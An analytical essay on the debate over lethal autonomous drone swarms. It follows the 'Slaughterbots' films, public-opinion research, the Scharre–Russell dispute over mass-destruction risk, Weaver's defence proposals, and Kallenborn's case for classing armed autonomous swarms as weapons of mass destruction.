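The Future of Life Institute (FLI) presented the first film as a warning and the sequel as proof that the threat had arrived. In *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), FLI acknowledged that critics had called the original unrealistic, and replied that armies had since used slaughterbots on the battlefield. But by then FLI was using "slaughterbots" to mean any anti-personnel autonomous weapon. The best-known example at the time was the disputed case of the Kargu-2 in Libya. Even if that drone, which is about the size of a dinner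 plate, did choose its own targets there, a few of them would be far less destructive than a cheap swarm that can kill half a city.

Other campaigners made *Immoral Code*, a film about whether a machine should ever decide to kill, which Human Rights Watch (2022) publicised. In it, the international lawyer Thompson Chengeta argues that machines can never understand the value of human life. That objection would apply even to a single robot that never made a mistake, so it doesn't depend on the number of drones or their price.

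### Whether films like this change opinion

No published experiment appears to have tested how *Slaughterbots* itself affects viewers' opinions. Researchers could do this fairly easily by showing the film to one randomly chosen group and something else to another, then comparing the groups' opinions immediately and again some weeks later.

The closest evidence is a survey experiment on science fiction and autonomous weapons that Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published in 2018. As they explained in Good Authority, they gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they had science fiction in mind, and the other half afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made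 a difference.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the keenest science fiction fans were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the effect was stronger if the film questions came first. When the researchers asked people to explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter concluded that most opposition came from real concerns about the weapons and owed little to activists' language.

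This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening name is enough to turn people against a weapon, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of *Slaughterbots*. Remembering that you once saw *The Terminator* is a much weaker experience than watching drones hunt students, and *Slaughterbots*, unlike Hollywood films, ends with a professor asking for a treaty. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 500 people in each half and opinion divided roughly evenly, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about six percentage points. The result for keen fans is also limited because they chose to watch science fiction rather than being assigned to, and whatever drew them to it might also have made them wary of autonomous weapons.

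Other experiments have found that opinion shifts when people are told what the weapons would do. In a 2015 American survey experiment summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 41% of people supported autonomous weapons when researchers described them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% did when researchers said they would protect American soldiers and work better. Horowitz similarly concludes from his own research, in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that support rises when people think the weapons are necessary. A government could presumably shift opinion this way as effectively as a campaigner could.

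More recently, Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The first finding complicates Russell's later view that the focus on accidental targeting was a strategic mistake. Even if he is right that this is the wrong argument to use on governments, it may be the better one for winning over the public, though the experiment didn't compare it with a warning about mass killing.

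Opinion polls can't settle the matter either. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that 56% of respondents to a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a Canadian group, thought nobody should develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. In 2018, after the film, Ipsos found 61% opposed to their use, and in October 2019 YouGov found that 73% of people in ten EU countries wanted their government to work towards a ban. The numbers rise, but the pollsters asked different questions in different countries. Long before the film came out, Carpenter had also surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that 55% opposed the weapons and 53% supported the campaign for a ban, as she described in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter?*

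There is even less evidence of an effect on policy. Andrew Yang shared the film while running for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and called for a global ban, but he didn't win. Jones thought the sequel's large audience put it in a good position to influence delegates at the December 2021 review conference. The same newsletter reported that the GGE, meeting in Geneva a few days after the film's release, had failed to reach consensus on anything.

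## The military analysts' case against the argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, wrote the best-known rebuttal to *Slaughterbots*. From 2009 to 2012 he led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, and he now works at the think tank CNAS.

Scharre disagrees with Russell mainly about mass destruction, and he has other concerns about autonomous weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), an interview with the organisation whose film he had attacked, he worried that they would help dictators. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on their own people, and machines would remove that check. He also explained why some people want a complete ban. Armies were supposed to mark and map their minefields, but many scattered mines from the air, so campaigners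 decided that armies could not be trusted with mines at all. Scharre called the same argument about autonomous weapons "pretty reasonable and defensible", though he didn't adopt it.

### The four assumptions

Scharre published his criticism in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on 22 December 2017. The opening, which his think tank reprinted as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), praises the film as propaganda and says that as an argument for a ban it "fails miserably". Scharre accepted that engineers could build the drone. He objected to the story around it, which he thought relied on four assumptions:

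1. Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
2. No effective defence against them exists.
3. Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

He thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Robert J. Marks, an engineering professor, reproduced the list approvingly in Mind Matters and agreed with him that the answer to a new weapon is newer technology.

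The four assumptions are a better objection to the film than to Russell's argument. The film's plot needs all four. If each had an even chance of being true, and they were independent, there would be one chance in sixteen that all four were true. But Russell's argument also covers attacks that don't need all four. The third and fourth wouldn't matter if a government attacked a city with its own drones, and the first and third wouldn't matter if a group could build its own swarm.

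Russell and his three FLI colleagues replied in the same magazine on 23 January 2018. They called scalability inescapable but concluded only that they "continue to find plausible" the view that autonomous weapons can become scalable WMD. Scharre's four assumptions concern what would have to happen for scalable weapons to become WMD.

### Whether governments would build them

Scharre later gave a military reason to doubt the first assumption. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that autonomous weapons are less useful against people than against equipment. If an army has to destroy enemy radars while the enemy is jamming its communications, it may have no good alternative to letting the drones choose their targets. People move slowly enough that an operator can usually stay involved. He allowed that Ukraine was a partial exception, because both sides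 there use drones against individual soldiers and jam each other's signals.

Scalability doesn't depend on why a government bought the drones. If a million of them can attack without supervision, they can do so whether the government bought them for a massacre or for a war against another army. A later government might also turn drones bought for war on civilians. Scharre's first assumption, as he worded it, is therefore stronger than Russell's argument requires, because nobody has to mass-produce drones as weapons of mass destruction for them to be used that way.

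Russell's argument requires some government to want huge numbers of anti-personnel drones, and the evidence for that is mixed. American strategists do want large numbers of drones. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) argued that swarms could help armies attack again, now that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces in one place. It explored how American forces might use swarms in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea. These are plans for fighting other armies, so many of the targets would presumably be vehicles, ships and air defences.

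Armies also find it hard to buy what they want. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon has called for. This somewhat supports Scharre's view that institutions matter as much as technology. It is weaker evidence about other governments, which may have fewer procurement rules or be fighting for survival.

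### Whether defences would work

"Every military technology has a countermeasure", Scharre wrote, and he noted that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and trap small drones. He thought chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. The filmmakers had anticipated this kind of defence and showed larger drones blasting holes in walls to let the smaller ones in. Scharre's answer was to put another layer of defence behind the first.

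In 2019 he gave Breaking Defense a longer list of defenses that included microwaves, nets and other drones. He added that "bullets work pretty well" and mentioned a friend who had shot down an American drone in Iraq in 2005.

Russell is less absolute about defences than the salesman in the film. "I imagine that people will come up with countermeasures", he said in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, and suggested an electromagnetic weapon or a rival cloud of drones. But he argued that mature autonomous weapons, arriving in millions, would be as unstoppable as a nuclear attack.

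Scharre is right that "unstoppable" is sales language, but the existence of a countermeasure is little evidence that drones can't cause mass destruction. Bunkers and missile interceptors are countermeasures to nuclear weapons, which are still weapons of mass destruction. The important questions are how many drones get through and how much each side has to spend. If a defence stops nine drones in ten, the attacker needs ten times as many to do the same damage, which might be far too expensive for a terrorist group but affordable for a large state.

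Scharre told Breaking Defense that as a threat grows, so does the incentive to invest in countermeasures. This puts his first two assumptions in tension, because a government that openly mass-produced micro-drones would also give everyone else a reason to prepare. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues for classing armed, fully autonomous swarms as WMD, but it also acknowledges that states might hang nets everywhere if slaughterbots became common.

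But a secret stockpile would give defenders no incentive to prepare until someone used it. Breaking Defense suggested that a mass attack with small drones might succeed only once, like the hijackings of September 2001. Even one successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

### Whether terrorists could get them and use them

In his last two objections, Scharre doubted that terrorists could obtain military autonomous drones in quantity and organise a large attack with them. He concedes that nobody can prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology is "already too ubiquitous to stop". He compared these cruder weapons to the cars that terrorists drive into crowds.

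Scharre also argued against a treaty, saying it would not stop terrorists from making crude weapons at home. Russell and his co-authors replied that the historical record contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive. They called it "at best, wishful thinking" to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. In 2019 Russell told Breaking Defense that, without a ban, legal mass production could make lethal swarms as easy to obtain as assault rifles.

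The two men have different military weapons in mind. Governments have been very good at keeping nuclear weapons and fighter jets away from terrorists, but have largely failed to do so with rifles. A palm-sized drone made by the million would be more like a rifle, so Russell seems right that some would reach terrorists.

The rifle comparison has a weakness, though, because the tens of millions of Kalashnikovs in private hands belong to an enormous number of people. They show how easily one person can get a rifle, but not how easily one group can collect a hundred thousand. To cause mass destruction, a group would have to obtain drones in bulk, perhaps from a government that deliberately armed a friendly militia, as Syria has armed Hezbollah. That is quite possible, but it would involve a state's decision, not just terrorists exploiting a poorly controlled market.

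On the fourth assumption, Russell's side again relied on scalability. One technical objection is that drones are hard to coordinate. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the displays up to the time of its article were at best "proto-swarms", in which one application sent commands to many drones that didn't communicate with one another. A true swarm needs a lot of bandwidth, and small, cheap drones have little energy to spare. This is a serious obstacle for an army that wants its drones to adapt to the enemy together, but it matters much less in Russell's scenario, where the drones don't need to coordinate.

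The attackers still have to coordinate with one another, and to raise money and prepare the launch without attracting police attention. Autonomy helps very little with this. The reply is weaker against Scharre's doubts on this point than against his doubts about defences.

### "Unlikely" and "plausible"

Scharre answered the four authors in an article in early February 2018. He thought the two sides agreed on what was technologically feasible. According to CNAS's extract from the article, he believed their remaining disagreements owed as much to "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology" as to science and engineering.

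Armed groups had just attacked a Russian base in Syria and a Saudi-flagged tanker with several drones at once. The CNAS analyst expected more such attacks, with more drones, more autonomy and eventually swarming. But according to a longer extract from his article, he thought non-state groups were unlikely to gain enough "scale and capability" to make "weapons of mass destruction" a reasonable description.

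This brought the sides closer together than their headlines suggested. Mass destruction could be both plausible, as one side said, and unlikely, as the other did. An event with a 5% chance of happening in the next twenty years is unlikely, but most people would want their government to act if it might kill 100,000 people. Scharre's prediction also covered only non-state groups. It did not address what a government could do with a large stock of drones, which is the simplest version of Russell's argument.

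His point about institutions explains why more engineering evidence wouldn't have settled the argument. A working prototype wouldn't have shown whether a defence ministry would order a million copies, or whether a city would buy nets in time. But the two sides also disagreed on some engineering questions, such as whether wire mesh can stop a small drone and whether a larger drone can remove the mesh first.

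*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report that Scharre wrote with a large group of other researchers, appeared the same month. It called arms-control talks and the development of norms critical, but said they were "unlikely to stop motivated non-state actors from conducting attacks". Scharre's scepticism about treaties thus applied mainly to terrorists. Russell's best answer is that a treaty doesn't have to stop every home-made weapon if it can stop factories from mass-producing weapons.

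### Nicholas Weaver's third position

Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher in Berkeley, wrote about the film a month before Scharre and was much more frightened by it. In *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017), he called autonomous weapons "a real threat today", but he didn't think anyone could prevent them. He also ran a small company that developed cheap autonomous drones, so he had practical knowledge of the subject and perhaps a commercial interest in it.

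Weaver concluded from rough estimates that mass production would not be difficult. He put the manufacturing cost at about $200 per drone, and thought that even North Korea could make them with a little smuggling. Slightly larger drones would not need a specialised factory. He also noticed that the necessary skills were spreading, as students at American military academies were already writing software for competitions between drone swarms.

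Weaver's most useful point is that the military research on countermeasures, which Scharre had treated as reassuring, was aimed at military problems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was working on protecting convoys from swarms. Soldiers defending a convoy can fire lasers and bullets in ways that would be unacceptable in a city, and they can use equipment that no police department could afford. Defenders also can't jam an autonomous drone's radio link to its operator, because it doesn't have one.

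Weaver wanted the government to fund research on cheap civilian defences before anyone needed them. A stray shot from such a system should "annoy or injure instead of maim or kill", and the equipment could not be secret, because police officers would carry it in their cars. He proposed that the National Science Foundation give many small grants to find promising ideas and that the Department of Homeland Security then prepare the best ones for production.

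This proposal is sensible whoever is right about mass destruction. Cities will need the defences even if they face only the smaller attacks that Scharre expects, and they will need them badly if Russell is right. The proposal is also compatible with a ban, just as research on vaccines is compatible with the ban on biological weapons.

Weaver is less convincing on whether the weapons are inevitable. He shows that they would be easy to make, but whether armies adopt a weapon also depends on how useful they find it and whether other governments would punish them for using it. Weaver says little about either. He also doesn't estimate how many people a swarm would kill, so his article supports Russell's claim about production more than his claim about mass destruction.

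### The objection that nobody has built them

About three years after the film came out, a sceptic made the simpler objection online that nobody seemed to be publicly developing slaughterbots, even though campaigners kept saying they were cheap and nearly within reach of existing technology. The sceptic suggested that they might be harder to build or less useful than the campaigners thought.

A defender of the film replied that it was a warning about the future, and that nobody had dismissed *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, on the grounds that the war hadn't happened. He also pointed to the Turkish Kargu as evidence that companies were building autonomous weapons.

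The first reply is only half right. The absence of a nuclear war is not evidence about whether nuclear bombs work, because everyone knows that governments have built thousands of them. But it was in question whether slaughterbots existed at all. People usually build things that are cheap, easy to make and useful, so each year in which nobody builds slaughterbots is some evidence that they lack at least one of those qualities. It isn't strong evidence, because armies can work in secret and take a long time to adopt even a very useful weapon.

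Russell answered such criticism in 2019, telling Breaking Defense that colleagues who worked on drones could build one to find and kill an individual "as a class project", and that the Swiss defence ministry had "made some to see if they would work — and they do". The Swiss experiment was narrower than this suggests. In April 2018 a government drone centre set off a small explosive charge against a model of a head and concluded that the victim would be very unlikely to survive. This confirmed that the charge in the film could kill, which few of the film's critics had disputed, but it didn't test whether a drone could find its intended target.

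The Economist's forecast is a better test. In December 2017 the magazine predicted that slaughterbots might seem "a lot less fictional" by 2022, when an American research programme on very small drones was due to end. By Russell's own account, a fully autonomous quadcopter in 2022 was still far bigger than those in the film. Software for recognising people had improved a great deal, but the hardware had not shrunk nearly as fast as the film led people to expect.

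Since then, the broad version of the objection can no longer be defended. Gordon (2026) wrote in August, in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, that armies were deploying and testing AI-guided drones in real wars, and a month later American soldiers flew a swarm in an exercise at Fort Bragg. But an AI-guided drone doesn't necessarily pick its own victims. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in October 2026 that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous.

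People have built drones that steer themselves to a target, and reportedly some that choose the target. Nobody is publicly known to have built a palm-sized drone that recognises and kills individuals, let alone a million such drones. The narrow version of the objection therefore still stands, although it is now mostly about size and quantity.

### Scharre's views in 2025

Scharre returned to these questions at length in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded with Rodriguez on 23 and 24 October 2025. By then he was making part of Russell's argument himself. He said that 10,000 drones at the front in Ukraine need about 10,000 people to fly them. Autonomy "totally breaks up the dynamic", he said, because one person could launch a swarm of 100 and leave it to carry out the mission. He added that an army might eventually be able to control a practically unlimited number.

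Scharre added an economic argument that Russell could also use. Each new pilot costs money to train, but software that replaces pilots costs almost nothing to copy once it is written. Scharre also thought that cheap drones would help weaker forces more than stronger ones. As evidence, he cited Ukraine, which had sunk or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drone boats costing a few tens of millions.

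But someone has to manufacture the drones themselves, transport them to the front and maintain them, and Scharre expects these physical constraints to persist. This is a better version of his 2017 case, because he accepts that autonomy removes one limit and asks how soon an attacker would run into the next.

Scharre expected militaries to adopt autonomous weapons slowly. He thought the weapons were likely to appear on battlefields within five to ten years, but only in isolated cases. Small swarms might follow in 15 to 20 years, and in 30 or 40 years warfare might become too fast for humans to manage. He blamed most of the delay on the militaries themselves. The US Air Force, for example, values pilots so highly that the people who fly its drones from bases in the United States wear flight suits. The Army, which cares much less about pilots, was quicker to automate take-off and landing in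 very similar aircraft.

These examples lend some support to what Scharre said in 2018 about institutions, but they come from an army at peace or fighting much weaker enemies. Scharre said that what works on the battlefield will eventually decide the matter, and Ukraine and Russia have had much stronger reasons to experiment. If reports of Russian and Ukrainian drones choosing their own targets are correct, the first stage of his forecast may already have been out of date when he made it. He also admitted in the interview that AI kept surprising him, with some things he had expected around 2040 already happening.

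Scharre no longer treated large numbers of killer drones as absurd. One danger he described was a government sending swarms of anti-personnel drones after people whom an algorithm had labelled as enemies because of their phone contacts, location or social media. This sounds much like the attack on the students in the film, but his attackers are governments, and he described the danger as greater harm to civilians, without calling it mass destruction.

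Scharre thought governments ought to agree on rules for swarms and autonomous weapons, but said "the scary stuff is things like biological weapons", particularly if AI helped people design them. He also considered the worst biological outcomes improbable, but added, "I kind of don't want to find out." Russell takes much the same attitude to drones. Scharre could defend treating the two threats differently by pointing out that an engineered disease might kill billions and would spread by itself, whereas someone has to build every drone. That would justify giving biological weapons priority, but it doesn't make a smaller catastrophe safe to ignore.

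Scharre called a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because no major military power supported one. He thought a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons was worth exploring, because armies would lose less by giving them up and the public finds them more repellent. He also observed that a soldier can climb out of a tank that a machine is attacking, but "you can't stop being a person." Such a ban is close to the remedy that FLI recommended in its second film, though Scharre did not accept that the weapons would cause mass destruction.

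### What they disagree about

Evidence could in principle settle some of the remaining disagreements, such as whether any government will buy anti-personnel autonomous drones by the hundred thousand. Orders and factories would be good evidence, and armies would find it hard to hide production on that scale for long. Large orders for drones that attack vehicles would be weaker evidence, though some of those drones might be easy to convert for use against people.

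Another question is whether civilian defences will arrive before a large attack, and whether they will cost less than the drones they stop. Scharre is confident because people have usually found a way to counter new weapons, but often only after large numbers of soldiers had died. He told Rodriguez that the inventor of the Gatling gun had hoped to save lives by reducing the number of soldiers on the battlefield. The machine guns that followed it killed large numbers of soldiers in the First World War.

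The sides also differ on how drones would reach terrorists. Russell expects them to spread like rifles, while Scharre expects governments to keep control of the best ones, leaving terrorists with home-made versions. Even if Russell is right, someone would still have to show that a single group could gather enough drones.

Finally, nobody knows how large a ground crew such an attack would need. If ten people can launch 100,000 drones, Russell is right that autonomy gives very few people enormous power. If it takes several thousand, the attacker needs something like an army, and most of those able to launch one would be governments.

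## Whether a drone swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction

Russell and Scharre disagreed about whether drones could ever be weapons of mass destruction, but they said little about what qualifies a weapon as one. The closest thing to an official definition dates from 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments had to specify which weapons fell outside its remit. It listed atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), it also included any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other listed weapons.

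That last clause could cover drones. It doesn't require a weapon to work by poison, disease or radiation, so carrying ordinary explosive doesn't rule drones out. Leaving a city's buildings intact doesn't rule them out either, since nerve gas does that too. Time's *ARMAMENTS* reported that Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, suggested a different test to the same commission, under which a weapon would qualify if it could destroy property and kill people as widely as a natural disaster such as an earthquake or a famine. Read literally, this test would exclude a swarm that spared buildings, although plagues and famines also spare them.

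The 1948 wording is hard to apply because the weapons it lists differ enormously in destructive effect. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a single pellet of the poison ricin. If a new weapon only has to be comparable to that, handguns would qualify as WMD, but if it has to be comparable to the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, most chemical attacks in history would not qualify.

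American usage is even less settled. Kallenborn (2020) notes in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that Seth Carus, who studied the term, found 20 definitions in the US government alone. Some list kinds of weapon, some are based on the amount of harm, and some combine the two.

Congress has also written at least four definitions of a WMD into law, as Del Terzo and Dunne (2025) explain in *When Is a Drug a Weapon?* The one in the criminal code covers bombs and grenades and sets no minimum number of victims. Prosecutors used it against Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and courts have applied it to people caught with pipe bombs. A single piloted drone carrying a grenade would presumably count. Two other laws require a weapon to threaten "a significant number of people", a number that Congress never specified. Another covers only chemical,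 biological and nuclear weapons, so it would exclude even a million drones armed with grenades.

### Kallenborn's three tests

In a May 2020 study for a US Air Force research centre, Kallenborn asked whether Russell was right about *Slaughterbots*, and he thanked Russell for his comments. He examined why governments treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differently from others, without expecting to settle the definition of a weapon of mass destruction. He found three reasons: these weapons can do far more harm, people have stronger moral objections to them, and they injure in unusual ways, such as through disease, poisoning and radiation.

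On harm, Kallenborn argued that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties because its owner can keep adding drones. He gave the example of 10,000 drones carrying large bombs and missiles. He had no real swarm attack to measure, so this first ground is a claim about what a large enough swarm could do. The closest case he found was in January 2018, when 13 drones made of plywood and tape attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all without injuries. The group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed a missile launcher worth $400 million, but Kallenborn could find no evidence for this.

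On morality, he argued that machines can't reliably tell civilians from combatants. An autonomous weapon would have to distinguish a rake from a rifle, perhaps through rain or smoke, and then work out whether the person holding the rifle is a soldier, a farmer or someone too badly wounded to fight. The risk to civilians also depends on whether the weapon can move. South Korea's automated gun turret stays in the demilitarised zone, where there are few civilians, but a turret on wheels might enter a village. Drones in a swarm also share information, so if one mistakes a convoy of refugees for an army convoy, it can pass the mistake on to all the others.

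This objection doesn't apply if a person chooses the targets, so Kallenborn counts a swarm as a weapon of mass destruction only if it is armed and fully autonomous, meaning that it moves and selects targets by itself. He defines a swarm as drones that communicate with one another. That would exclude a million drones that each searched for targets alone, but he adds that any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties could qualify.

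Swarms fail the test of unusual injuries, because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. Kallenborn doesn't explain why passing two tests out of three is enough. The failed test matters in practice, because unusual injuries are the reason for gas masks, vaccines and radiation detectors. He accepts that it would make no sense for organisations that develop such equipment to take on drones, but he thinks organisations that try to prevent mass-casualty terrorism should.

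### Too indiscriminate or too selective

Kallenborn's moral objection is hard to reconcile with Russell's fear that a swarm could select its victims. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kallenborn said that the two basic properties of traditional WMD are that they do a great deal of harm and that their users can't control it. Russell worries about a weapon that its users can control very well. Kallenborn's own study describes autonomous swarms as inherently indiscriminate, but later warns that they might appeal to governments planning genocide, because ethnic features are often visible to a camera.

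Both claims could be true of the same machine. To decide whether a stranger is a combatant, a machine has to interpret what is happening around him, but it can sort people by sex, apparent age or skin colour from a rough assessment of their appearance. An attacker who didn't mind mistakes could therefore use machines to select people by appearance long before anyone could build one that identifies combatants. Russell made a similar point on the podcast, saying that even if engineers can make weapons that select targets carefully, they can also make careless ones for use against civilians.

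Better recognition software would affect the two arguments for the label differently. It would weaken Kallenborn's second ground, which he says may hold only in the short run. But it would make Russell's swarm more dangerous, because the swarm could kill one group and spare the neighbours. It would be very odd to stop calling a swarm a weapon of mass destruction when it had become more capable of genocide.

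Kallenborn seems to share this intuition when he discusses other weapons. He worried on the podcast that drones might let armies control where a chemical or biological agent goes, which would remove one of their reasons for giving up such agents. He thought more control made a WMD worse in that case. The 1948 formula suits Russell's argument better, because under it only destructive effect matters.

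### Four jobs for a weapon of mass destruction

Kallenborn also asked how well swarms would serve the purposes for which states and terrorists have wanted WMD. He considered how much harm a swarm could do, how easily defenders could stop it, how well it could hide and how long it could stay in one place.

He thought swarms would be best at killing large numbers of people. Foot soldiers usually have little protection against attack from the air, and civilians in a crowd have almost none. His claim is a judgement about which targets are vulnerable, since he did not estimate how many people a swarm of a given size would kill.

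He thought swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent. A threat deters only if the enemy believes it would work, and there are far more defences against drones than against nuclear weapons. He cited an inventory of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. That count doesn't show how well any of them works, which he admitted was still uncertain.

*Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, an essay that was online by July 2026, takes a more alarming view, calling such drones "an entirely new class of WMD". It argues that they would deter better than chemical or biological weapons, because a swarm could threaten a whole city without spreading beyond it, whereas a disease might spread back to the country that released it. Both views could be right, because Kallenborn was mainly comparing swarms with nuclear weapons, and a swarm could be a worse deterrent than a nuclear missile but a better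 one than anthrax.

Kallenborn concluded that whether a drone swarm could achieve area denial, which means making a place too dangerous for an enemy to enter, would depend on the circumstances. Small drones soon run out of power, bad weather can ground them, and the enemy can attack a station used to recharge them.

Kallenborn expected few states to choose swarms for assassination. A swarm is noisy and easy to see, so the victim might escape, and any drones that fell would give investigators clues. A single drone would be much stealthier. A swarm might suit an attacker who wanted publicity, or who needed to overwhelm bodyguards and didn't mind being identified. The clues left by fallen drones make it somewhat less plausible that nobody could find out who sent them, as happens in *Slaughterbots*, although Kallenborn also thought that investigators would struggle to locate someone who controlled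 the drones from far away.

On the whole, these verdicts place swarms closer to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. Two months later, in an article defending the term WMD, Kallenborn grouped swarms with chemical weapons, some biological weapons and potentially low-yield nuclear weapons. A summary of a talk he gave in 2021, published by the terrorism research centre START, specifies that he meant non-contagious biological weapons. On the podcast he thought that a swarm of a million drones might do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

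### What the label would change

Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have its clearest legal effects on the ocean floor and in space. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty forbid states from placing nuclear weapons "and other weapons of mass destruction" there, and neither defines the phrase. If the member states agreed with Kallenborn that the phrase covers armed autonomous swarms, they could not station them there. He thinks armies might otherwise want to, since robots need no air or food. But a government that badly wanted swarms in space might leave the treaty, which would also free it to put nuclear weapons there. Kallenborn argues that states should accept the limit on drones to avoid that.

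None of this would affect a shipping container full of drones in a warehouse. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons wouldn't apply either, because each bans a particular kind of weapon. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep WMD away from terrorists, is more relevant to Russell's worry. But it covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the Council would have to extend it. Kallenborn suggested adding ready-made autonomous swarms and the software that lets drones cooperate and choose targets. Russell would presumably welcome the first addition, but he thinks trying to contain software is futile.

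The label might also change how governments respond to an attack. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn argued that the United States should declare autonomous swarms to be WMD and consider using force against anyone who used them. He thought that a 10,000-drone attack on civilians might justify intervening in a war, but that two drones sent against a military base probably would not.

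Deciding whether a drone swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction requires a threshold. Kallenborn proposed a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the size of their weapons. In *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020), he used a rule of thumb of 1,000 drones, each carrying a hand grenade's worth of explosive, and admitted that it was arbitrary. He recognized that a country might respond to a limit of 1,000 by building a swarm of 999, but thought the limit would still be useful because defenders would be less likely to face 10,000.

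### The case against widening the term

One objection to any threshold based on numbers is that almost every weapon passes it in bulk. A hundred thousand rifles or artillery shells can kill a great many people. Kallenborn's answer, in the Modern War Institute article, was that various factors limit the size of conventional weapons while few limit the size of a swarm. As evidence he cited Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. These were unarmed display drones, so their growth in number doesn't show how quickly people can scale up an autonomous attack. Kallenborn dealt with the reverse problem, that a swarm might be tiny, by pointing out that nearly all traditional WMD also come in trivial amounts.

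The objection has some historical support. In March 1945, American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with incendiary bombs, a death toll comparable to Hiroshima's. Three years later, the UN commission left incendiary bombs off its list of weapons of mass destruction. One difference is that burning Tokyo took hundreds of aircraft and thousands of airmen, while a single crew dropped the bomb on Hiroshima. If that difference explains why the list included atomic bombs but not incendiary ones, then Russell has a better reply to the objection than Kallenborn does, because Russell argues that autonomy would let a few people do what once took an army.

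This reply does not fit chemical weapons, which were also on the list. Gas did not let a few people kill a city in the First World War. Armies of millions used it for years, and according to Kallenborn's figures it caused more than 1.3 million casualties, including about 90,000 deaths. Nobody has found a principle that explains the whole list, so whether drones belong on it is partly for governments to decide.

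Some critics would replace the term "weapon of mass destruction", which they find too vague, with "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), since anyone can check whether a weapon contains a nerve agent. Kallenborn replies that CBRN groups together things that are just as different. A criminal who throws acid and a government with a chemical arsenal both use chemicals, and radiological weapons would probably kill few people quickly. He also points out that a list offers no guidance on what to do about a new weapon, but governments can write a treaty on a new weapon without first deciding its category, as they did with blinding lasers.

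The Iraq war is a more serious reason that critics distrust the term "weapons of mass destruction". Before the 2003 invasion, President George W. Bush's administration used it for the chemical and biological weapons it accused Iraq of hiding. Critics argue that the term made the public as afraid of these as of nuclear weapons. Kallenborn answers with a 2012 Washington Post poll, in which 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, rising to 63% if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. He concludes that chemical weapons alarm people even when nobody mentions WMD.

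The poll does show that, but it doesn't show that the broader phrase adds nothing, because the pollsters didn't ask a comparable group about "weapons of mass destruction". It also gives little support to Kallenborn's hopes for the label. If the words "chemical weapons" frightened people, that may be because of a century of horror at gas, and putting drones in the same category wouldn't make people feel that horror about drones.

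A related worry is that a wider label would weaken the taboo on nuclear weapons, the strong expectation since 1945 that nobody will use them. If the same phrase covers a hydrogen bomb and a thousand drones with grenades, the bomb may seem less exceptional. A wider label could also give a government that reserves the right to answer a WMD attack with nuclear weapons one more occasion to use them. The category already includes chemical weapons, though, and their use in Syria did not lead to a nuclear response, so adding drones would probably increase this danger only slightly.

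Kallenborn weighs these drawbacks against the success of past arms control. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but none of them joined the landmine ban. The label "weapon of mass destruction" probably explains little of this difference. Landmines are useful to land armies, whereas chemical and biological weapons often were not, and the nuclear treaty allowed all three countries to keep their arsenals. If large armies find autonomous swarms as useful as they found landmines, calling swarms weapons of mass destruction is unlikely to make them give swarms up.

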